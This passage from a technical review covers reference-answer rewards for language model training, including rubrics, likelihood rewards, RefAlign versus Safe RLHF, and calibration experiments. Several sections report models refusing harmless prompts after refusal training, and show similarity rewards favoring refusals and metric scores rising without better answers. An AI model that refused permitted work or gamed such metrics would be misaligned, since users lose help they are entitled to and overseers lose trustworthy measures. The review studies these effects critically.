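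The rubric can also turn one detail of a reference answer into a requirement. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' medical examples, the reference recommends about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over four hours, and the rubric makes that dose an essential criterion. If the reference were wrong, the policy would learn the wrong dose.

Much of a rubric may not come from the reference answer. In one chemistry example, the reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene, but the rubric has seven items, including an explanation of polarity. The model that wrote the rubric must have taken most of these from the question or its own knowledge.

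Gunjal and colleagues tested how much the reference contributes by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In the rubric runs, it read all the criteria and gave one rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up their weights. The scores are for 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

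| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |

The policy trained on rubrics written from references scored 12 points higher than the one trained on plain ratings. Writing the rubrics without references lowered the score by 3.9 points, about a third of the gain. Using a stronger model to write the rubrics can recover some of that loss, since training on rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references led to a score of 34.2%. Policies trained on rubrics that o3-mini wrote from references score 35.9% in one table and 37.2% in another, a difference of 1.3 points, so small gaps such as the 1.1-point lead over rubrics written by people could be chance.

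HealthBench probably favors this method because the test also grades answers with rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 20,000 medical prompts from other sources and found that the method had only a small advantage over a judge that was given the reference answer when rating responses.

Other groups use no outside references. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model draws yes-or-no criteria from a pseudo-reference, an answer that a model synthesized. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) write checklists from the prompt alone and report gains of up to 11.1 points on IFEval. Writing a checklist from the prompt alone works well when the prompt spells out its requirements, such as three bullet points and a mention of Paris. The basil prompt doesn't list any, so whoever writes the checklist has to know what usually turns the leaves yellow.

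### The probability of the reference answer

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, developers can measure how probable the reference answer is after that reasoning, without a judge or a metric. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) call their version VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*.

They start from the usual reward for a checkable question, which is 1 if the policy's answer y equals the reference y* and 0 otherwise. Given the reasoning z, the expected reward is

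Σ_y π(y|x, z) · 1[y = y*] = π(y*|x, z),

because every term in the sum except one is zero. The policy therefore doesn't need to write an answer. The training program puts the reference answer after the reasoning and reads off its probability. Averaging over the reasoning that the policy might write gives the objective J = E_z[π(y*|x, z)], and the product rule gives its gradient:

∇J = E_z{ π(y*|x, z) · [∇ log π(z|x) + ∇ log π(y*|x, z)] }.

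The first term makes reasoning more likely if it leads to the reference answer. The second is SFT on the reference answer, weighted by the probability of that answer given the reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "7 apples" and the correct answer is 6, the weight is close to zero, so the policy barely learns to write 6 after reasoning that concludes 7. The reward is also less noisy than checking one sampled answer. If the reasoning leads to the right answer 30% of the time, the check gives 1 or 0 by chance, while VeriFree always gives 0.3.

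Zhou and colleagues compared VeriFree with a reward from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to check answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the checking model. The two smaller policies showed almost no difference between the two rewards.

VeriFree multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the reference answer, so one unlikely token can make the score very low. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product becomes five times as large, but the average only moves from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR therefore uses the average as its reward.

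RLPR also subtracts the average probability that the reference gets without reasoning, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The amount subtracted is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it makes no difference when GRPO compares the group, except where the limit applies. Reasoning that makes the reference less probable than it is without reasoning gets a reward of 0, however large the drop. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6 on seven reasoning benchmarks with RLPR, 49.4 with their reproduction of VeriFree and 52.0 with a checking model.

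Neither reward gives direct credit to a correct answer in different words. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, address this by asking whether the same reasoning would lead to both the policy's answer and the reference. The policy writes M pieces of reasoning, z₁ to z_M, and an answer y earns

R(y) = Σⱼ π(y|x, zⱼ) π(y*|x, zⱼ) / Σⱼ π(y|x, zⱼ).

This is the average probability of the reference answer, with more weight on reasoning that would also produce y. One of Xiao and colleagues' examples asks whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference answer is "No". Suppose one piece of reasoning argues against determinism and another argues for it, with these invented probabilities:

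| Answer | After reasoning against | After reasoning for | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (the reference) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| "Quantum physics is not deterministic" | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| "Yes" | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

The full sentence gets the same reward as the reference, whereas an exact-match check would give it zero. Averaged over all the answers the policy might write, the Conditional Expectation Reward equals the probability of an exact match, so it spreads the same total reward over more answers.

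The Conditional Expectation Reward can also give credit to wrong answers. For an arithmetic question with the answer 14, the policy's answer of 13 earned a reward of 0.31. In mathematics, a rule that recognizes equivalent expressions is more reliable, and averaging its score with the Conditional Expectation Reward gave the best results. After training on general questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 52.3 with the Conditional Expectation Reward alone, 52.5 with the combination, 51.8 with a checking model and 48.4 with VeriFree.

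### Why long answers are harder

These results come from questions with short answers. Zhou and colleagues kept only training questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, and their general tests were multiple choice. Xiao and colleagues also tested on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) use the logarithm of the reference's probability and adjust the credit for each reasoning token, but they too count an answer as correct only if it matches exactly.

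A model is very unlikely to reproduce a long reference answer word for word. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is 0.125 for three tokens and less than one in 10³⁰ for 100 tokens. Even excellent reasoning about basil can't make one particular 100-word reply likely, because many other replies would be just as good.

Averaging the token probabilities avoids the tiny numbers, but most of the average still reflects ordinary grammar rather than the reasoning. For example, "water" is likely after "Let the soil dry out before you" whatever the reasoning was. The Conditional Expectation Reward may also lose its advantage on long answers, because a long answer is usually far more probable after its own reasoning than after any other. That reasoning then gets nearly all the weight, and the reward becomes almost the same as VeriFree's.

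In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tested these rewards on long answers, using about 50,000 mathematical proofs and a similar number of general instructions. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the reference answers higher probability. With Llama-3.2-3B on proofs, VeriFree's reward left perplexity at its starting value of 3.62. Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward lowered it to 3.04, the same as SFT.

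The policy reached that score by shortening its reasoning from 474 tokens to about nine, including formatting, so training had in effect turned into SFT. Keeping the reasoning long made the scores worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that an earlier method beat SFT on long answers after about ten times as much training. Perplexity also favors SFT, which minimizes it directly, and doesn't measure whether the answers were helpful.

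### The rewards on the same prompts

Jiang and colleagues compared most of these rewards on open-ended prompts. They drew 10,000 prompts at random from a set of 100,000, with reference answers written by GPT-4o-mini. They trained for one pass over the prompts with GRPO and three with SFT. The reward model was the newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and the rubric judge was GPT-4o-mini.

Each score below averages five tests: AlpacaEval with length control, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, IFEval and FollowBench, which gives a model more and more constraints to follow. MT-Bench keeps its ten-point scale, so it barely affects the average. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge.

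| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| GRPO, random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| SFT, 10,000 prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| GRPO, RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| GRPO, rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| GRPO, reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| SFT, 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
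| GRPO, RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

The methods, from BLEU to RLVRR, rank in the same order for all three policies, which is stronger evidence than any single gap. RLPR scored within a point of SFT each time, much as Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results would suggest. RLVRR beat SFT on the same prompts by 3.2 to 4.4 points. It beat SFT trained on ten times the data by only 0.6 to 1.5 points, though Jiang and colleagues also call that lead substantial.

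On the two Qwen models, about three quarters of RLVRR's lead over the reward model came from IFEval and FollowBench. Training with programs that check length and formatting is good preparation for those tests. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the lead was between 0.8 and 1.6 points, small enough to be due to chance. On Llama, RLVRR had a larger lead on AlpacaEval, at 4.2 points.

In the 3B run, removing the style checks from the reward lowered the average from 31.1 to 28.3, and removing the content score lowered it to 18.1. Replacing the LCS with a count of the keywords present lowered it to 17.8, because the policy wrote very long answers to fit more keywords in. Choosing the same number of keywords at random gave 27.0, so GPT-4o-mini's choice of keywords added about four points.

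RLVRR also seems to teach the policy something that SFT does not. On training prompts, the SFT model's answers had higher BLEU scores against the references than RLVRR's did, but on new prompts RLVRR's answers scored higher. Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned a fresh 3B model on the RLVRR policy's answers using SFT. It averaged 29.2, compared with 26.7 for SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers to the same number of prompts.

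### Against DPO

Jiang and colleagues also ran DPO on the instruction-tuned versions of the models. Each model wrote five answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini picked the best and worst to form a preference pair. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the references for RLVRR, so this is close to the comparison missing from the RefAlign experiments.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
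|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.3 | 41.0 | 40.9 |
| DPO | 33.1 | 44.0 | 43.9 |
| GRPO, reward model | 33.7 | 44.5 | 44.3 |
| GRPO, RLVRR | 36.4 | 46.4 | 46.3 |

RLVRR scored 2.4 to 3.3 points higher than DPO. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini was more useful for writing references and checks than for labeling pairs, but the DPO runs look weak because they raised the AlpacaEval score by only about one point on each model. Meng and colleagues' DPO run gained 14 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though it used about six times as many prompts and a different model to label the pairs. DPO also learned from pairs collected before training, while RLVRR scored new answers throughout training.

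### Do the answers become alike?

A reward based on a few fixed keywords might push the policy toward a single way of answering. To test this, Jiang and colleagues sampled five answers to each test prompt and calculated Self-BLEU, the BLEU overlap between answers by the same model, where lower values mean more variety. The model trained with RLVRR scored 24.0, the one trained with a reward model 23.9 and Qwen's own instruction-tuned model 23.7, so RLVRR caused no visible loss of variety in wording.

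Self-BLEU can't show whether the advice varies. Five replies that all blame overwatering in different words would get a low score, which indicates diversity, even though a policy that sometimes suggested more light would vary in a way that matters more to users. But the best of RLVRR's five answers averaged 33.2 on the tests, against 30.8 for the reward model, so its samples were at least as useful to choose from.

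### Why BLEU fell below imitation

Jiang and colleagues' BLEU runs scored 2.9 to 4.7 points below SFT. In Chang and colleagues' main comparison, the BLEU runs beat one pass of SFT on both Qwen models and came close to a reward model. The two studies used the same Qwen base models, algorithm and judge, but differed in most other respects.

| | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
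| Prompts | The 5,000 with the lowest initial BLEU scores, from a pool of 50,000 mostly about writing | 10,000 at random |
| Reference answers | From an existing dataset; people wrote 45.2% of those in the pool | GPT-4o-mini |
| SFT | One pass, with a longer run as a check | Three passes |
| Reward model | Skywork v0.2, 8 billion parameters | Skywork V2, 8 billion parameters |
| Longest answer in GRPO | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
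| Tests | MT-Bench, WildBench and two versions of Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, IFEval and FollowBench |

Part of the conflict comes from how long SFT ran. Counting repeats, Jiang and colleagues trained their SFT models on 30,000 examples, while Chang and colleagues trained their one-pass models on 5,000. Chang and colleagues also did a longer run with 40,000, and in that run SFT beat BLEU on both Qwen models. So with similar amounts of SFT, SFT did better than BLEU on these models in both studies.

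The teacher probably widened the gap. On Arena-Hard, the 7B model scored 22.1 after one pass of SFT in Chang and colleagues' study and 53.2 after SFT in Jiang and colleagues'. With BLEU as the reward, the difference was much smaller, 29.3 against 44.1. GPT-4o-mini's answers are probably more consistent than a mixture of human and model writing, which makes them easier to imitate.

Neither explanation accounts for why the gap between BLEU and the reward model was 1.3 points on the 7B model in Chang and colleagues' study but 5.7 in Jiang and colleagues'. Prompt selection could explain most of the difference, since BLEU did much worse on random prompts in Chang and colleagues' tests. The newer reward model may also have contributed a little.

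The results also depend on the choice of tests. AlpacaEval, which Chang and colleagues didn't use, accounts for about half of BLEU's deficit against SFT on the 3B model and a little less on the 7B model. On Llama, BLEU raised the Arena-Hard score from 34.3 to 39.6 but lowered the IFEval score from 76.8 to 69.2. Wang and colleagues' embedding reward was similarly weak on IFEval.

A fairly small experiment could separate these causes by pairing each of two prompt sets (hard and random) with each of two reference sets (the original dataset's and GPT-4o-mini's). For each of the four combinations, researchers would train one policy with SFT, one with BLEU and one with the same reward model. They would give SFT the same number of passes each time and score all 12 policies on the same tests. If BLEU fell well behind the reward model only when trained on random prompts, prompt selection would be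 the main cause. If BLEU fell behind SFT only when trained with GPT-4o-mini's answers, the main cause would be the teacher.

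## Experiments on harmlessness and on stated confidence

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard barely test harmlessness, so Zhao and colleagues tested it separately. They gave RefAlign a helpful and a harmless reference answer for each prompt, and compared the resulting model with Beaver-v3.0, which was trained on human preference labels for both qualities. They also adapted RefAlign to train models to state their confidence in an answer.

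### Safe RLHF and its two models

The Beaver models come from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed reply can be judged more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Asking the two questions separately also made the labels more consistent, with workers agreeing 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

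The helpfulness labels train an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness labels train a cost model, C, which scores harmful answers higher. If y_h is the more harmful answer in a pair and y_l the less harmful one, its loss is

−log σ(C(x, y_h) − C(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_h C(x, y_h)) − log σ(s_l C(x, y_l)),

where s is +1 for an answer that workers marked as harmful and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two give the cost a meaningful zero. An answer with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss if workers called it harmful and 2.13 if they called it safe, so the model learns to give harmful answers positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

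The policy then learns to maximize the average of R − λC. Suppose a detailed harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1.5, and a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −2. With λ at 0.2, the harmful answer scores 1.7 and the refusal 0.9. With λ at 1, they score 0.5 and 2.5. The algorithm raises λ while the policy's average cost is above a limit and lowers it when the average is below. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of λ from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate values did worse than adjusting λ during training.

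A limit on average harmfulness still allows some very harmful answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several later variants, including HC-RLHF, which requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and SafeDPO, which removes the reinforcement learning step.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a supervised fine-tuned model, and ran three rounds of labeling and training. From the second round, researchers also attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. The share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3.0, which people also rated as more helpful.

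### Two reference answers in place of two models

RefAlign replaces the reward model with similarity to a helpful reference answer and the cost model with similarity to a harmless one. It calculates an advantage from each and adds them with a weight α:

A = A_help + α · A_harm.

Zhao and colleagues set α to 4. When one answer was both the most helpful and the safest, they set α to 0 so that the same similarity would not count five times.

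If a user asks how to kill a neighbor's basil without getting caught, the policy might write one reply with instructions and another that suggests talking to the neighbor. Their similarities to the helpful reference are 0.70 and 0.62, which gives advantages of +0.04 and −0.04. Their similarities to the harmless reference are 0.55 and 0.61, which gives advantages of −0.03 and +0.03. The harmless advantages are multiplied by 4 before being added, so the combined advantages are 0.04 − 0.12 = −0.08 for the instructions and +0.08 for the suggestion, and training favors the safer reply.

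The weight stays fixed throughout training, the arrangement that did worse in Dai and colleagues' tests. RefAlign could not easily copy their adjustable weight because it has no natural limit to enforce. A cost above zero means an answer is probably harmful, but a similarity of 0.61 to a harmless reference doesn't show whether the answer is safe.

### The test against Beaver-v3.0

Zhao and colleagues also started from Alpaca-7B. They trained it with two sets of reference answers, one from the Safe RLHF project's human-labeled dataset and one written by Llama-3.3-70B.

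The test used 83 inappropriate questions that Dai and colleagues wrote to cover the 14 categories of harm. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with Beaver-v3.0's in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. The table converts the published percentages into counts. Two of the results imply 82 questions instead of 83.

| Model compared with Beaver-v3.0 | Harmlessness: wins, ties, losses | Helpfulness: wins, ties, losses |
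|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, the starting model | 14, 16, 53 | 11, 9, 63 |
| Beaver-v1.0 | 17, 18, 48 | 24, 9, 50 |
| Beaver-v2.0 | 30, 21, 32 | 24, 17, 42 |
| RefAlign, human-labeled answers | 12, 9, 62 | 32, 14, 37 |
| RefAlign, Llama-3.3-70B's answers | 40, 19, 24 | 41, 13, 29 |
| The same, sampling four answers instead of two | 35, 10, 37 | 35, 13, 35 |
| The same, METEOR instead of BERTScore | 24, 16, 43 | 28, 11, 43 |

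With Llama-3.3-70B's answers as references, RefAlign won more contests than it lost against Beaver-v3.0 on both harmlessness and helpfulness. If the two models were equally likely to win each contest, the probability of a split at least this uneven, ignoring ties, would be about 0.06 for harmlessness and 0.19 for helpfulness (sign test), so neither lead is firm evidence that RefAlign is better. The lead also disappeared when the policy sampled four answers per prompt instead of two. These results suggest that RefAlign with BERTScore and a strong teacher roughly matched Beaver-v3.0 on these questions.

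With the human-labeled answers as references, RefAlign won 12 contests on harmlessness and lost 62, while the starting model had won 14. Training on these references made the model much more helpful, but this test did not show that it made the model safer.

This second result comes closest to a direct comparison between reference answers and human preference labels. Both methods used human-labeled data from the same project, but Beaver learned from the comparisons, while RefAlign learned only from answers that had done well in them. The comparisons were far more useful for harmlessness. Part of the gap is due to Beaver-v3.0's three rounds of training on new data. But Beaver-v1.0 had only one round and still won slightly more contests on harmlessness than RefAlign did with these answers.

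One likely reason is that comparing two bad answers still gives a useful preference label, but the better one is a poor reference. Many answers in the dataset were weak because Dai and colleagues generated them with models that were still being trained. In one example, a user asks for their bank balance, and one answer says $50 while the other says $105.39. Both figures are invented, and the second answer is labeled better and safer. A reward model learns little from this pair, but RefAlign rewards the policy for inventing a balance of $105.39.

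Zhao and colleagues' data filtering may also have contributed. They removed pairs with no safe answer, but by their description, a pair with one harmful answer could stay. If workers had judged the harmful answer more helpful, it would have become the helpful reference. The weight of 4 on harmlessness would only partly offset this.

The results from the two sets of references show that RefAlign can transfer safe behavior if the reference answers already show it. They give no sign that similarity can extract safe behavior from mediocre answers. Llama-3.3-70B had been through Meta's own safety training, so its answers passed on the results of earlier preference data. The experiment also doesn't test plain imitation through SFT on Llama-3.3-70B's answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required reinforcement learning.

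GPT-4o's verdicts on harmlessness may also reflect helpfulness and detail, because the prompt asked it to consider both while giving priority to harmlessness. This could count against Alpaca-7B, whose answers averaged 356 characters, but it shouldn't favor RefAlign over Beaver-v3.0, whose answers were longer than RefAlign's (1,012 characters against 884).

### Scores on 3,000 prompts

Zhao and colleagues also scored answers to about 3,000 prompts with a reward model and a cost model from the Safe RLHF project. Higher rewards mean more helpful answers, and lower costs mean safer ones.

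| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | −1.1 | 2.1 |
| Beaver-v3.0 | −0.4 | −4.9 |
| RefAlign with METEOR | −1.5 | −3.3 |
| RefAlign with BERTScore | 0.0 | −4.2 |

RefAlign with BERTScore had the best reward and Beaver-v3.0 had the lowest cost, although GPT-4o ranked RefAlign above Beaver-v3.0 on harmlessness. The cost model may favor Beaver, because it was trained on the same rounds of human labels used in training the Beaver models. Both methods moved the average cost from the harmful side of zero to well within the safe side.

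RefAlign's answers fell into two clusters, one of which had low costs and low rewards. The researchers traced this cluster to Llama-3.3-70B, which tends to answer inappropriate questions with a short refusal. RefAlign had learned to do the same, and the reward model scored the refusals as harmless but unhelpful.

### What a refusal fails to teach

From a reference refusal, the policy learns that one prompt deserved a refusal, but not which part of the prompt was the problem or how much help would have been acceptable. Someone who asks how to make money from drug sales look legal should not get a method, but a novelist could reasonably get a general account of how money laundering works. A refusal of the first request doesn't show whether that general account would have been acceptable.

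Rewarding similarity to a reference answer also encourages refusals, because refusals resemble one another much more than helpful answers do. Suppose a refusal scores 0.95 when the reference is a refusal and 0.30 when it is a helpful answer, while a helpful answer scores 0.30 and 0.70 respectively. If the policy can't predict which kind of reference a prompt has, refusing scores higher on average whenever the chance that the reference is a refusal exceeds 38%. At 40%, refusing averages 0.56 and helping averages 0.54, even though helping would be right 60% of the time.

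BERTScore recall also has the opposite weakness. Extra text rarely lowers it, so a policy can match a two-sentence refusal in its opening lines and then write almost anything. In one of RefAlign's examples, a user asked how to complain to the management after someone insulted them. The model said it could not give specific advice, then gave several paragraphs of sensible advice, such as noting the names of witnesses. The question was harmless, so the refusal was only a nuisance, but the reward would have been much the same if harmful instructions had followed it.

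Experiments with imitation show that the wording of a refusal matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They kept the requests the same and changed the answers. Some included a stock refusal, some gave only the reason for refusing, and some gave a reason that named the requested act. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then complied with harmful requests from two test sets and with harmless but dangerous-sounding questions from XSTest.

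| Answers to harmful requests in training | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then the reason | 2% | 2% | 39% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% |
| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% |
| Reason naming the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% |

The model trained on stock refusals with reasons declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained on reasons alone gave instructions. Dropping the stock refusal made little difference to safety on four sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Average compliance with these prompts was 20% without the stock refusal and 21% with it. If this carries over to similarity rewards, the short refusals in RefAlign's second reference set were a poor choice, and answers from a teacher that explains the problem would be better references.

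The harmless prompts in the training data matter as much. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took harmful requests and removed the harmful part, keeping the innocent wording. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet legally. After SFT on only harmful requests and refusals, an uncensored Llama-3 model refused all of these harmless versions, up from 4% before the training.

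Even with about 22,000 ordinary instructions and helpful answers added, the model still refused 96% of school mathematics problems. With only 248 harmless prompts modeled on the harmful ones, it refused 1%. Attacks from Sorry-Bench succeeded 8% of the time with these prompts, compared with 1% with the ordinary instructions and 86% before training. The model still refused 59% of the hardest harmless prompts, compared with 17% before training. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses refusals that are worded differently. Even so, the results suggest that a developer who uses refusals as references also needs harmless prompts that are worded like the harmful ones and paired with helpful references.

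Other recent methods directly reward the decision to help. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) points out that safety has no ground truth like that of mathematics. It uses a safety classifier that gives a point for complying with a sensitive but acceptable request and nothing for an excessive refusal. *SAVeR²* (2026) has separate rewards for harmless prompts. These rewards check that the model's reasoning identifies the prompt as harmless and that the answer is useful and consistent with the reasoning.

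No one seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of whether a model trained with a similarity reward resists jailbreaks or refuses too often, though one may exist. Jiang and colleagues' main results for RLVRR include no safety test, and Shi and colleagues relied on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RefAlign's 83 questions are open requests for harmful help, so they don't show how the model would respond to a disguised request.

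### Bias and toxicity after RLSR

Wang and colleagues tested RLSR on 18 benchmarks, two of them related to harm. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model relies on social stereotypes. In the version of ToxiGen that such benchmark suites use, the model judges whether a statement about a group is hateful. The table gives accuracy after training on the Tulu data.

| Training | BBQ, Llama-8B | BBQ, Qwen-7B | BBQ, Qwen-32B | ToxiGen, Llama-8B | ToxiGen, Qwen-7B | ToxiGen, Qwen-32B |
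|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.89 | 49.31 | 51.44 | 42.66 | 57.13 | 81.49 |
| SFT | 49.19 | 47.22 | 51.72 | 56.70 | 56.70 | 54.89 |
| RLSR, small embedder | 46.75 | 50.39 | 51.86 | 43.30 | 56.91 | 81.06 |
| RLSR, large embedder | 47.05 | 49.54 | 51.64 | 44.26 | 57.45 | 86.17 |
| SFT then RLSR, large embedder | 50.75 | 52.20 | 55.15 | 49.26 | 56.81 | 70.74 |

On BBQ, SFT scored higher than RLSR for Llama-8B and lower for Qwen-7B, and the two methods were level for Qwen-32B. Using both in sequence gave the highest score for all three models.

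The ToxiGen scores of the smaller models probably mean very little. Two SFT models scored exactly 56.70, and one RLSR model scored 43.30, which is 100 minus 56.70. Models would get these scores if they gave the same answer to every question. Only Qwen-32B clearly recognized hateful statements. SFT reduced its accuracy by 27 points, while RLSR preserved or improved it. After training on the Infinity data, it scored 67.02 with SFT and 77.66 or 86.38 with RLSR, depending on the embedder. This fits the earlier finding that RLSR damages a model's existing abilities less than SFT. Neither benchmark tests whether a model declines to write hateful statements, which is different from recognizing them.

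### Teaching a model to state its confidence

A model that is sometimes wrong is safer to use if it says when it is unsure. In *When to Trust LLMs*, Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. In their first attempt, they used a single reward model to score whether the confidence suited the answer. The policy's stated confidence became more accurate but its answers got worse, possibly because a bad answer with low confidence could earn a high reward.

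The final method, CONQORD, has two rewards. A reward model trained on Anthropic's human preference data scores the quality of each answer. The second compares each answer in a batch with the others and is positive when better answers come with higher confidence.

RefAlign replaces the quality model with BERTScore similarity to the preferred answers in CONQORD's dataset. It also compares only answers to the same prompt. For K answers with similarity rewards Rᵢ and confidences cᵢ, answer i gets

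R_conf = 1/(K − 1) · Σⱼ (cᵢ − cⱼ)(Rᵢ − Rⱼ),

summed over the other answers. Half of this is added to the usual advantage.

Suppose the policy writes two answers with rewards of 0.70 and 0.62, so the usual advantages are +0.04 and −0.04. If the better answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the worse one 0.4, R_conf is 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 for both. Adding half of it gives advantages of +0.06 and −0.02. If the confidences are swapped, R_conf is −0.04 for both and the advantages become +0.02 and −0.06. The policy therefore gets a smaller penalty for the worse answer when it states lower confidence in it. With two answers and this weight, the worse answer cannot get a positive advantage, so RefAlign avoids the problem in Tao and colleagues' first attempt.

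The usual measure of success is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Zhao and colleagues compared RefAlign with CONQORD's published scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on 500 questions from Natural Questions.

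| Model | TruthfulQA ECE, CONQORD | TruthfulQA ECE, RefAlign | Natural Questions ECE, CONQORD | Natural Questions ECE, RefAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.186 | 0.018 | 0.227 | 0.014 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.494 | 0.016 | 0.292 | 0.021 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.147 | 0.138 | 0.237 | 0.130 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.023 | 0.145 | 0.028 | 0.254 |

RefAlign had a much lower error than CONQORD with both Llama models, and its answers were more accurate in all eight comparisons. With Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, accuracy was 35.4% for RefAlign and 23.9% for CONQORD. Unlike in the safety experiment, reference answers did better here without help from a stronger teacher model, since both methods used human-labeled preference data.

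Mistral-7B was the exception. CONQORD's error was far lower than RefAlign's on both tests, and on Natural Questions RefAlign's error was higher than the original model's 0.226. This may be partly because Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral with a learning rate 16 times lower than the Llama models' and with twice as many prompts per update, so training may have changed it very little.

### Why a low calibration error can mislead

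RefAlign's confidence reward depends only on the difference between two confidences. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 get the same reward as 0.5 and 0, so the reward doesn't tie average confidence to the model's accuracy. The reward alone therefore can't explain an error as low as 0.018.

A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 even if its stated confidence gives users no information about which answers to trust. For example, a model that answers 354 of 1,000 questions correctly and states a confidence of 0.354 every time has an ECE of 0, because all its answers fall into one group, where accuracy equals confidence. A second model has the same accuracy but states 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.1 whenever it is wrong. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its ECE is 0.1 because each group is off by 0.1.

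Tao and colleagues also reported the correlation between confidence and correctness, which reveals this problem. On TruthfulQA, CONQORD gave Mistral-7B an ECE of 0.023 but a correlation of only 0.15. The original Zephyr-7B had an ECE of 0.213 and a correlation of 0.35, so its confidence better indicated which answers were right, even though its ECE was nine times as large.

They also tested whether the confidence was useful by having the system look up information before answering whenever CONQORD's confidence fell below a threshold. This significantly improved accuracy on those questions. A model that always states 0.354 would look up everything or nothing. Zhao and colleagues report ECE and accuracy for RefAlign but neither a correlation nor a lookup test, so the ECE of 0.018 for Llama-2-7B could come from a model that states lower confidence when it is wrong or from one that states nearly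 the same confidence every time.

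## Experiments in which the score rose and the answers did not improve

BLEU and ROUGE scores can rise without the answers getting better, just as a model's calibration error can fall without its stated confidence becoming more useful. Researchers in translation and summarization ran into this problem with BLEU and ROUGE years before anyone used these metrics to train chat models.

### Early training on BLEU and ROUGE

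In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) first trained small networks by imitation. They then let each network write the last two or three words of a sentence, rewarded it according to the BLEU or ROUGE score, and increased the number of words until the network wrote whole sentences. ROUGE-2 on news headlines rose from 13.01 to 16.22, and BLEU on German–English translation from 17.74 to 20.73.

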